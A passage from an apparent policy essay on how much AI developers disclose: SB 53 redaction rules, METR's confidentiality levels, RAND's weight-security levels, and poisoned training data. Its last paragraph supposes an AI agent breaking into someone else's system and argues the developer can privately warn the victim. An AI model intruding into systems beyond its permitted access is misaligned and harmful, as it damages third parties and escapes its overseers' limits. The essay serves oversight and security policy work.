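Parts of this already exist. SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted original for five years. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing. The last row is the weakest in practice. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce sends the full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's own board, and in early December Byrne's committee was still waiting for Anthropic to decide on a confidential copy.

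A general security rating could inform the public without helping thieves much. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, describes 38 ways to attack a developer to steal a model's weights. It also defines five security levels, ranging from stopping amateurs to withstanding the most capable states. Google DeepMind has since used these levels in its safety framework, and SB 53 now requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights.

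If a developer announced that it had reached RAND's third level, customers would learn roughly which attackers it could resist, but not how. They would need an evaluator to confirm the claim. The levels concern theft, so a developer could guard its weights well and still train them on poisoned data.

The case for secrecy is weakest when an agent has broken into someone else's system, because the developer can warn the victim privately without publishing the method or revealing anything about how it trains its models. The victim needs to know within hours or days, and the developer can send a first warning before it finishes its investigation.
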